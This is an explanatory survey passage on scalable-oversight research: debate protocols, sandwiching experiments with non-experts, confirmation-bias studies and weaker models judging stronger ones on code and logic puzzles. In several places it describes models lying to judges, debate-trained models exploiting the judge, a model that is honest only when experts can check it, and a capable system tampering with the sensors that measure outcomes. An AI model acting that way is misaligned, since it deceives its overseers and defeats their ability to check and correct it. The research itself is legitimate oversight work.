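An AI system is easy to copy for cross-examination, but human debaters need a substitute for copying. One suggestion was to use teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers from the notes made up to that point. Another was to replay the debate whenever someone gave an unexpected answer, which relies on good faith. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical cases. In theory, it also allows debate to settle problems beyond PSPACE.

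Barnes and Christiano changed the rules further in 2020. For example, they found that a liar could gain an advantage by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the liar gives it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes removes the incentive to exaggerate.

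That year the team also advertised for outsiders to attack the protocol. According to *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, they had a pipeline for selecting good judges by then and were offering $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. None of the rules they tried solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

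Later researchers mostly chose a different kind of question. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University ran debates about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and any short passages the debaters quoted. The software marked genuine quotations so that debaters could not pass off invented ones as real.

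The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension tests. The experimenters kept questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong. They dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the text. A patient reader could find the correct answers, so the experimenters didn't need specialists to supply them.

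Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team. Competitive debaters practise arguing for whatever side they are given, so recruiting them partly solved the problem of debaters who lie unconvincingly. Judges could ask questions, gave a probability after each round, and decided when to stop.

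Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters added consultancy four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate did no better than consultancy.

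Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues obtained a better result with AI debaters the following year in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also used QuALITY stories and verified quotations, but their debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote sixteen drafts of each statement, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and 900 words. The experimenters recruited 30 judges and, after a trial period, kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. This method is close to what Irving and Askell had suggested and doesn't use the correct answers to choose the judges. The judges gave 953 verdicts in the main test.

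| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone | Reader with the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% | about 50% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% | about 50% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% |

The figures of about 50% come from the probabilities judges gave before the debate began, and those for readers with the whole story are estimates. In the 2023 trial, judges began 91% of debates with a probability between 45% and 55%. This addresses the concern that judges might already know the answer, since they hadn't read the stories and so weren't experts on them.

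Consultancy's success in 2023 depended partly on how well the adviser could lie. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was a worse liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a badly told lie but may never fully trust an honest adviser. If so, GPT-4's consultancy score is probably better evidence of its weakness as a liar than of how consultancy would work with later models.

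### How the judges went wrong

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judges were. The 2023 trial scored them by the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Giving even odds at the start scores −1. Putting 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct verdicts. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they did worse than if they had given even odds at the start. Even in debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

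The judges in the 2024 trial were more cautious and tended to be underconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. A system for training AI could likewise leave doubtful cases unlabelled, but it would then provide no supervision on perhaps a third of the questions, presumably including many of the hardest.

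Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reviewed the debates, about two dozen, in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of them the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 17% the judge misread or misinterpreted the question, as the layperson in the P and BPP debate had done. A quarter of the mistakes came from stopping after one round, before either side could answer the other. A debate could have several faults, so the percentages overlap. None of these faults is ignorance of a subject, and practice or a stricter procedure might correct most of them.

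The judges also differed in skill. Two of them judged a combined 36 human debates and got every one right, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this may be luck, but it fits the idea that judging is a skill of its own. For future work, the same paper recommends recruiting skilled judges who are not experts in the subject and giving them training and feedback.

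Questioning the debaters mattered less in the 2024 trial than it had at OpenAI. Judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript, which surprised Khan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that questions about a plot are easy to understand without help, so judges have fewer misunderstandings to clear up than in a debate about complexity classes.

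The design of a debate can also matter more than who judges it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which used the same collection of stories and found that debate did not significantly help judges. Those debates had only one or two turns, so the debaters had little need to make arguments that would survive a reply. The judges also had 90 seconds with the story, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters.

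### Stronger debaters and later trials

Debate is useful for supervision only if it keeps working as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges by comparing debaters of different strength. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and the judges' accuracy rose. With a single adviser, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped dishonest advisers most, and accuracy fell.

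This is encouraging, but choosing the best of sixteen drafts is a mild form of pressure compared with training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of hidden-story questions and found that judges became more accurate when models learned to debate by arguing against themselves. That improvement may not continue with more training, given the more recent finding that debate training tends to produce debaters who exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

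These trials may also have measured the wrong thing. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* criticises the use of judge accuracy and proposes a measure based on the difference between agents' scores. Scores matter because the judge's verdict is also the debaters' reward. Two procedures could produce equally accurate verdicts but give debaters quite different incentives to be honest, for instance if the judge is barely persuaded in one and nearly certain in the other.

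By 2026, Carro and colleagues had reported that people, unlike weaker AI models, correct their judgments through debate. The story trials are earlier evidence that debate can help a human judge. In the 2023 trials the debaters were all people, and in 2024 they were copies of a model now far behind the best ones.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

Some of the difference between the physics and story trials comes from the standard of success. The story judges averaged 84% and 88%, so neither group would have met OpenAI's target of more than 90%. But that target is very demanding for the story trials, because even readers with the whole story sometimes disagree with the answer key. The physics team also looked for the hardest questions and the most effective lies, whereas the later groups wanted to know whether debate beats consultancy on average.

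The more important difference is that the judges in the story trials lacked information, because the experimenters had withheld a text that the judges could have understood. Debaters can close such a gap by quoting the text, and surprisingly little quotation was needed. The human debaters in 2023 revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these trials depend heavily on verified quotations, since without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

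In the ice-cube puzzle, the judge could read the entire question and still not know how to think about it. A quotation from a physics textbook may not close this conceptual gap, because the judge has to understand the quotation and see how it applies. Barnes and colleagues had also tried debates with hidden texts, but they settled on physics partly because its concepts would confuse the judge, a problem they thought debate would eventually have to overcome.

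Giving the judge everything the debaters can see would close a gap in information but not a gap in expertise. A judge given the whole story could answer the question after an hour of reading, but a judge given the whole physics puzzle would still need to learn some physics.

Explaining the missing concepts during the debate can take a very long argument. Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for some of their physics answers in steps a layperson could follow. They had around thirty claims with less than half of each argument written. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A physicist can use a much shorter argument, but trusts the concepts in it partly because of years of experience, which is hard to convey in a debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues have a similar concern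 that a debater might have expert intuition and practical know-how but be unable to justify them briefly.

An expert judging superhuman work could face either gap. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug because it has found a pattern across more clinical trials than anyone could read. If a pharmacologist would recognise the pattern, the debaters can point to the decisive results, and the expert is in much the same position as the story judges. The evidence from the debate trials is then fairly encouraging, as long as the expert can verify the data.

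But if the recommendation depends on an idea that pharmacologists don't have, the expert is more like the people who judged the ice-cube debates. The objection to expert judges is more serious in this case. Specialists can look up missing facts and already have the concepts of their field, so the questions still beyond them will often require new concepts. The story trials provide little evidence about how debate would work on such questions, and the physics trials are discouraging.

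Experts would still have some advantages over those physics judges. They know related concepts, so they may need shorter explanations, and they have more practice at noticing when a term changes meaning partway through an argument. They could also take longer. The OpenAI team wanted a verdict within ten minutes, and the able judges in its early trials spent about an hour, but a physicist may spend weeks learning an unfamiliar idea before deciding whether it is right.

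## Sandwiching: experts supply the answers and non-experts do the overseeing

In sandwiching, non-experts oversee the model and experts only score the results. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed the design in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. GPT-3's training data included so much about illness that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on the internet. But it was trained to imitate text, so by default it gave the sort of advice those strangers give. Cotra wanted researchers to practise getting the better advice out of it.

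Cotra's design uses a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For health advice, the less capable group might be people with no medical training and the more capable group might be doctors. The less capable group tries to get the model to give answers the doctors would approve of, using whatever tools help, including a debate between two copies of the model. Cotra wanted tasks in which a person has to judge whether the work is good, so she excluded tasks like Go, where a program can learn from who won.

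Bowman and colleagues turned this proposal into a procedure with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts prompt or train the model, check its work, and repeat until they are convinced it does the task well. They may not consult the experts or read anything the experts have written. The experts examine the model only after the non-experts are convinced. They compare it with one they have supervised carefully themselves, to get an idea of how well it could have done. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again.

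The non-experts have to decide for themselves when the model is good enough. People supervising a superhuman system would have to do the same, since nobody could tell them that they had stopped too soon. Bowman and colleagues therefore want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without correction from the outer loop.

### What leaks in if experts help with the training

In the discussion of Cotra's proposal, one critic insisted that the experts should have no part in training, not even as a source of data. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized this more as a major goal.

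Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of answers written by doctors. Its advice will probably improve, and another commenter worried that this would make sandwiching too easy. But the doctors would be supervising the model, so the experiment would show only that a model can learn from people who know the answers. The same method would be useless on a question that no doctor can answer.

Even a little expert help can raise a model's score. When Bowman and colleagues showed their model five sample questions with the correct answers before each exam question, its score rose from 57.2% to 61.9%. They warn that this may be higher than anyone could get from the model without experts.

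Expert judgement can also enter through the outer loop. If researchers try thirty methods and keep the one that the experts score highest, the experts have in effect chosen the method, even though they never spoke to the non-experts. To guard against this, the researchers could test the chosen method once on a new task and accept the result.

The rule lets the non-experts draw on everything the model learned in training, including expert knowledge. A language model has some medical knowledge because it was trained on medical research, but its training data also included a great deal of outdated and mistaken writing. The non-experts can't have an expert tell them which parts to believe.

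### Going past the best human

Sandwiching is possible only while some people are better than the model at the task. Cotra thought that researchers might still do most of the necessary work in that period. If the same tools helped laypeople match the judgements of nurses, nurses match those of doctors, and doctors match those of leading specialists, she saw no particular reason why they should stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Her argument assumes that the tools also work in law and programming, and that nobody has built the more able group's expertise into them. If she is right, experiments that rely on experts can support a method that works without them. Michael's case for testing oversight on laypeople and then giving it to experts has the same form. One doubt about both arguments is that knowledge no human has may be harder to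 convey than knowledge experts already have.

The assumption of continuity is quite reasonable from a layperson's point of view. She can't tell whether the model is just below or just above the best specialist, so her task hardly changes when the model overtakes the specialist, although nobody can then tell her whether she got it right. The change is greater for the specialists, who become less capable than the model, as the layperson already was.

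The model's behaviour might also change once experts can no longer check its answers. In a sandwiching experiment, an expert could catch the model lying on any question. A model that told the truth only when somebody could check would pass at every level of human ability, and no experiment scored by experts could distinguish it from an honest one. Cotra conceded that her proposal doesn't directly deal with models that behave well only until they can safely stop. She hoped that milder versions would appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, so that researchers could study them.

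Cotra's argument covers only a small step past the best humans. Before taking another, we would want to know that the last one had succeeded, and there would be no more capable people to check. Sometimes we can judge by outcomes instead, as when a model's returns show that it picks stocks better than anyone alive. But Cotra didn't want researchers to rely on outcomes early on, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the cameras and sensors people use to measure them. She thought relying on outcomes would postpone the problem when researchers should be practising for it, which is also the complaint against relying on expert judges.

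### The client who cannot check the contract

Critics in the same discussion expected the non-experts to end up with work that looked good to them but wasn't. One critic compared the situation to a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and whose lawyer doesn't know what she wants. The top group in this sandwich would be business owners who are also experts in contract law. To solve the problem, an ordinary owner and her lawyer would have to produce a contract as good as theirs. The critic pointed out that people have faced this problem for centuries, and doubted that they had a good solution.

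People have partial solutions, but most involve another expert. The owner can pay a second lawyer to read the contract, and a judge with legal training can make the first lawyer pay damages if he was negligent. This somewhat supports the idea that people will still need experts when they use AI systems for important work.

However, the owner could do things with an AI system that she can't do with a lawyer. She could ask it about clause nine, wipe its memory and ask again to see whether the answer changed. She could also have two copies argue against each other without wondering, as she might with two lawyers, whether they were friends.

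Cotra agreed that work which only looks good is a major problem, and that solving it might require new ideas. She thought attempting sandwiching problems could help people find them.

Another commenter thought medical advice was too easy a test because people largely agree on how to judge it. On moral questions, people often disagree about the standard itself. It is hard to see how to run a sandwiching experiment on those questions, since people would first have to agree on who counts as an expert.

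### A first test with exam questions and stories

In the first test of the proposal, Bowman and colleagues simply let people chat with the model. It had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had been trained as a helpful assistant.

One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used the same QuALITY stories as later debate trials. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They could scroll through the story or ask the model about it. A commenter on Cotra's proposal had suggested creating non-experts this way, by giving capable people too little time.

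The company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. In each group, one person did so well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) that the researchers left them out. These two seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, and they had beaten the model, whereas sandwiching requires non-experts who are less capable than the model at the task. But leaving them out made it harder to notice cases in which the model was no help.

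| | Exam questions | Stories with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of the methods tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Votes counted more when people were more confident. In the best model-only method, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and a scoring model picked one version.

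People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. On the exam questions, the average person made up just over half the difference between their unaided score and the experts' score. On the stories, the average person made up a little under two-thirds of it.

No experts took part. Answers were scored against an answer key, which works only until models are more accurate than the key. The 90% figure for exam questions is an earlier guess at what a committee of specialists would score. The "experts" on the stories were people with time to read them, so the story task tested an information gap, much as the story debates did, while the exam questions often required specialist knowledge.

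Participants worked out sensible ways to question the model. On exam questions, they learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked the model whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation between questions to spot inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up.

The non-experts could still be very confident in a wrong answer. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The group was therefore almost certain and wrong on about 16 questions, and a supervisor who trained a model on its verdicts would teach the model those mistakes.

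The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which breaks the rule about keeping experts out. Bowman and colleagues showed them the answers to encourage them to try different strategies. This probably didn't affect the scores much, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

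*Confirmation bias* offers another explanation of the exam results. People may have answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A person and a model can do well together this way even if the person is bad at telling when the model is wrong.

The researchers found in the original transcripts that participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one. The later published version of *Confirmation bias* reports that accuracy was highest when they sent none. The difference was larger in a replication with a stronger model. If cross-examining the model raised the scores, we might have expected longer conversations to go with better answers.

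But people probably ask more about questions they find difficult, and they would get more of these wrong even if asking helped. The reanalysis's conclusion is only that deferring may explain some of the gain. The pattern also did not appear on the stories, where participants had too little time to learn many answers for themselves.

A person could score much higher by deferring to the model, without overseeing it at all. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60. She will get about 15 of the guesses right, so she scores about 55% alone. The model scores 70%. If she answers the 40 questions she knows and copies the model's answers to the rest, she can expect 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 correct answers. This is much better than either does alone, but she accepts all of the model's mistakes on the 60 questions she couldn't answer, about 18 in total.

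This calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of what she knows. If the model instead correctly answers all 40 questions she knows, it gets only 30 of the other 60 right. Deferring then gives her 70%, the same as the model alone.

The same arithmetic comes close to the real exam results. A person who scores 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the others must know about 43% of the answers. If she answers the remaining questions by copying a model that is right on 57.2% of them, she should score 75.6%. The participants averaged 75.4%. On the stories, the calculation gives about 72%, below the participants' 76.8%.

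The close match on the exam questions may be a coincidence. Real people have hunches as well as knowledge, and they and the model probably struggled with some of the same questions. Still, we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether the participants were overseeing the model or deferring to it. The worry that judges may already know the answers therefore applies to these laypeople too.

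Deferring becomes less useful as models improve. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, the person would add only two percentage points to its score. Cotra's requirement that a method work at several levels of ability would help expose this, because the benefit would disappear among people who knew none of the answers.

### Checking a model that is usually right

The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* used questions that laypeople would find hard. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, got four questions with two options each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, asked directly, was right on three of each person's four questions.

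Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Of the 192 participants, 72 got that question right, compared with about 96 expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. So some people managed to oversee the model, but the overall score implies that participants also got about a hundred questions wrong when the model's direct answer was right.

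Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, which amounts to a single-turn debate. Reading them didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. These participants did better than the others when the model's answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. That result gives a little support to the idea that judges should hear both sides.

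In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; the actual rate was 75%. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

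The lists didn't help. People with them scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results suggest that some people in the main experiment might have done better without the AI.

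After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who found that one of GPT-4's claims was true may have taken this as a reason to believe its conclusion. Participants' confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so they weren't ignoring what they found. But the problem persisted when the researchers offered $15 for every correct answer.

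Some participants had worked or studied in medicine or law, but the researchers found no significant effect of that experience on performance. They looked at all four subjects together, however, so a doctor might still have had an advantage on the surgery questions. An expert who can check an answer directly needs to rely less on the model's reputation. When the questions are too hard for her to check, she may be just as tempted as a non-expert to trust a model that is usually right.

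*Confirmation bias* notes that its results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, because it tested only simple methods and no multi-turn debates. In the story trials, a judge who always believed the single adviser would have scored only 50%. But someone supervising a strong model will often know or be able to guess which answer the model prefers, and will expect that answer to be right. As of 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a modern AI model did by arguing for the answer it preferred.

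### Non-experts who specify software

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to a problem like the business owner's. People now ask AI systems to build whole websites from a short description, often without knowing how to check the result. Someone who wants a recipe-sharing site may not realise how many decisions that involves.

In their method, an AI system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user about one part at a time. The user answers most questions by choosing from a list or ranking the options, and can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". The answers affect which questions come next. At the end, a model writes a detailed specification that a developer or another AI system could work from.

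In this design, the expert takes no part until the document is finished, and then judges how well it matches what the user wanted. To run this on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues collected information about real websites and had a language model write a specification for each. They treated these specifications as what the users wanted, and another model checked how many of the requirements appeared in the new documents.

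Across 37 test cases with GPT-5 as the writer, the new documents met 67.0% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% for ordinary conversation with the user and 48.1% for a coding tool working from the short description alone. Zhou and colleagues report the largest improvement, 54%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that is relative to ordinary conversation, which did worse with that model than asking no questions. The improvement over Google's own coding tool was about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 61.8% and the best alternative 59.7%.

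Most of the users were also language models. They had instructions to act like non-experts, but they could see the target specification as they answered the questions, so their answers could draw on the work of whoever wrote it. One real non-expert completed ten cases, and those documents also improved as the person answered more questions. But this person was also working from requirements that the researchers had supplied.

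Zhou and colleagues then trained the system that asks the questions. At first they penalised it only when a simulated user answered "don't care". In a test with GPT-5 doing the other jobs, this training raised the score from 61.6% to 62.9%. Adding an "expert reward", which depends on how well the result matches the target specification, raised it to 65.9%. More than two-thirds of the improvement came with a reward that breaks the rule Cotra endorsed, because it trained the system on the standard that was meant for testing it.

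Zhou and colleagues see their method as a way to rely less on expert supervision, but they don't intend it for safety-critical work, which they say still requires expert oversight.

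## Weaker models as judges of code, logic and other tasks

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model to judge stronger ones. They can then change the judge's ability while keeping the questions and debaters the same, which is hard to do with people. This lets them study how capable a judge must be before debate helps, and whether some judges are so capable that debate adds nothing.

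*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a large early study of this kind at Google DeepMind. The study simplified sandwiching by replacing the non-experts with weaker models and the experts with existing answer keys. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All of these models are now far behind the best ones.

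The judges answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, as in the story trials, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any gap between them had to come from ability.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the adviser in a consultancy argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether the judge does better after a debate than by simply answering the question alone. On the text questions, the results depended on the judge:

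| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article withheld | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters, so they had little to teach it unless information was withheld from it. The two judges of intermediate ability are the best guide to oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. On tasks that came with an article, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best by reading it.

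Kenton and colleagues suspect that these judges had little training in judging debates, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. Accuracy may fall because a weak judge then relies more on its own poor argument than on the debaters' better ones.

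The study also had the stronger model argue for the answer it preferred, which is closer to how people use AI systems. On the text questions with nothing withheld, Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer 84% of the time. When it argued unopposed for a wrong answer, the judges usually believed it. They noticed its mistakes much more often when a second copy argued for the other answer, though they also doubted it a little more often when it was right. If the verdicts were used as a training signal, debate would reward fewer of the model's mistakes.

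### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both can then say more, and the judge marks the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution in both conditions.

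The code problems were 976 programming-contest tasks. A solution counted as right if it passed a set of tests the judge couldn't see. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy would have been misleading. If a model solves 70 problems out of 100 and the judge approves every solution, the judge is right 70% of the time but has caught no mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of the judge's rejections that are correct with the share of wrong solutions it rejects. The score for right solutions does the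 same with approvals. The judge who approves everything gets about 0.82 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A perfect judge would score 1, and a "point" below means 0.01.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) |
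| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The Gemini result is the most encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests that a judge can check many answers it could not have produced. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it correctly judged about 92% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions after a debate and about 81% after a consultancy.

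The largest gain came from Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, the next version of the same Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 solved about twice as many of these puzzles as Opus 4.5, but supervising a model one version ahead is still a modest challenge compared with supervising a superhuman one. The gap was smaller on code, where each judge's solve rate was 8 to 14 percentage points below its debater's.

Most of the benefit of debate came from catching wrong solutions. In the Gemini pairing, the judge approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates. Approving bad work is the more important mistake to prevent in training because it teaches a model to produce more of it, whereas rejecting good work only withholds a reward.

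### When the critic helps

Every debater model was better at telling whether a solution was right than at solving the problem, including in the two pairings where debate failed. So the relative ease of checking can't explain why debate failed in only those two.

Elasky and colleagues propose two other conditions. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was hardly better or was slightly worse. In the three that succeeded, the judge became about as good as the critic at recognising mistakes, scoring within 3 points of it after a debate.

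The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as evidence. The researchers had a Claude Opus model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Judges in the successful pairings checked in at least 78% of cases, whether or not there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates. Qwen3-4B also checked less when there was a critic.

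One of the programming tasks shows how a good criticism helps. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The program must also recognise when no such tree exists.

When n = 3, there are two possible trees. If two nodes hang directly from the top one, the subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the nodes form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. The smallest possible total is therefore 5. In general, the top node contributes n and each of the other n − 1 nodes contributes at least 1, so the minimum is 2n − 1.

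The proposer's program rejected only values of s below n, so it would accept n = 3 and s = 3 and try to build a tree that can't exist. When the judge was given only the program, it worked through the task's three sample inputs and a trivial case with two nodes, found them all correct and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum for s. The judge rederived it, checked the case n = 3, s = 3, which neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

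The critic had reduced a question about the whole program to one about a three-node tree. The judge needed to follow a short argument but didn't need to know how to write the correct program. This was the goal of the 2018 proposal, and here it didn't require a long debate.

In another task, the judge failed to make an even simpler check. The proposer's program sets a number m to 1, doubles it while it is smaller than n, and then prints 4m. If n is 0, m stays at 1 and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic pointed out this case, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0.

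The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table of test cases in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule to print 1 when n was 0. It dismissed the criticism and approved the program with 99% confidence. A better critic wouldn't have helped much, because the judge already had everything it needed to find the error. A first-year programming student could have found it by following a few lines of code.

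Judges also have good reason to check critics, who wrongly objected to a correct solution in about 1% to 2% of the logic debates and 3% to 11% of the code debates. In one logic debate, Opus 4.6, acting as critic, worked out the right grid but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. It repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the row again.

### A threshold, a gap or a badly worded instruction

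*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, an informal account of the same research, attributes the results to a threshold in the judge's ability, similar to one Irving and Askell had thought possible. The three judges that benefited belonged to the most capable pairings. Less capable judges were less likely to check the critic's claims and made more errors when they did.

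The gpt-oss result doesn't fit this explanation very well. Without any help, gpt-oss-20B had a macro-F1 of 0.79 when it judged its debater's programs, while Qwen3.5-35B, which debate helped a great deal, had only 0.66 on its own debater's programs. The two judges saw different programs, so these scores don't directly compare their ability. But they suggest that debate may have failed in the gpt-oss pairing partly because the critic had nothing to add. If so, the judge was too close in ability to its critic rather than too weak.

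The two conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings are too few to establish a law. They also acknowledge that the logic puzzles were much harder than the code problems, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to be sceptical of the proposer's defence and to construct its own test of the solution. Without these instructions, the gain for the Qwen3.5 pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The judge's score in debates hardly changed, but its score in consultancies, where there was no critic, rose from 0.69 to 0.77. This means part of the original gain came from instructions that made the judge worse in consultancies.

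A transcript from that pairing suggests how this can happen. Both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, concluding that one line would corrupt the data in a special case. The line just above it prevented that case. The judge had followed its instruction to look for a counterexample and invented one when it found none. An expert judge who is confident in their own analysis could also overrule debaters who are right, so a second opinion on the judge's objections might be as useful as one on the proposer's answer.

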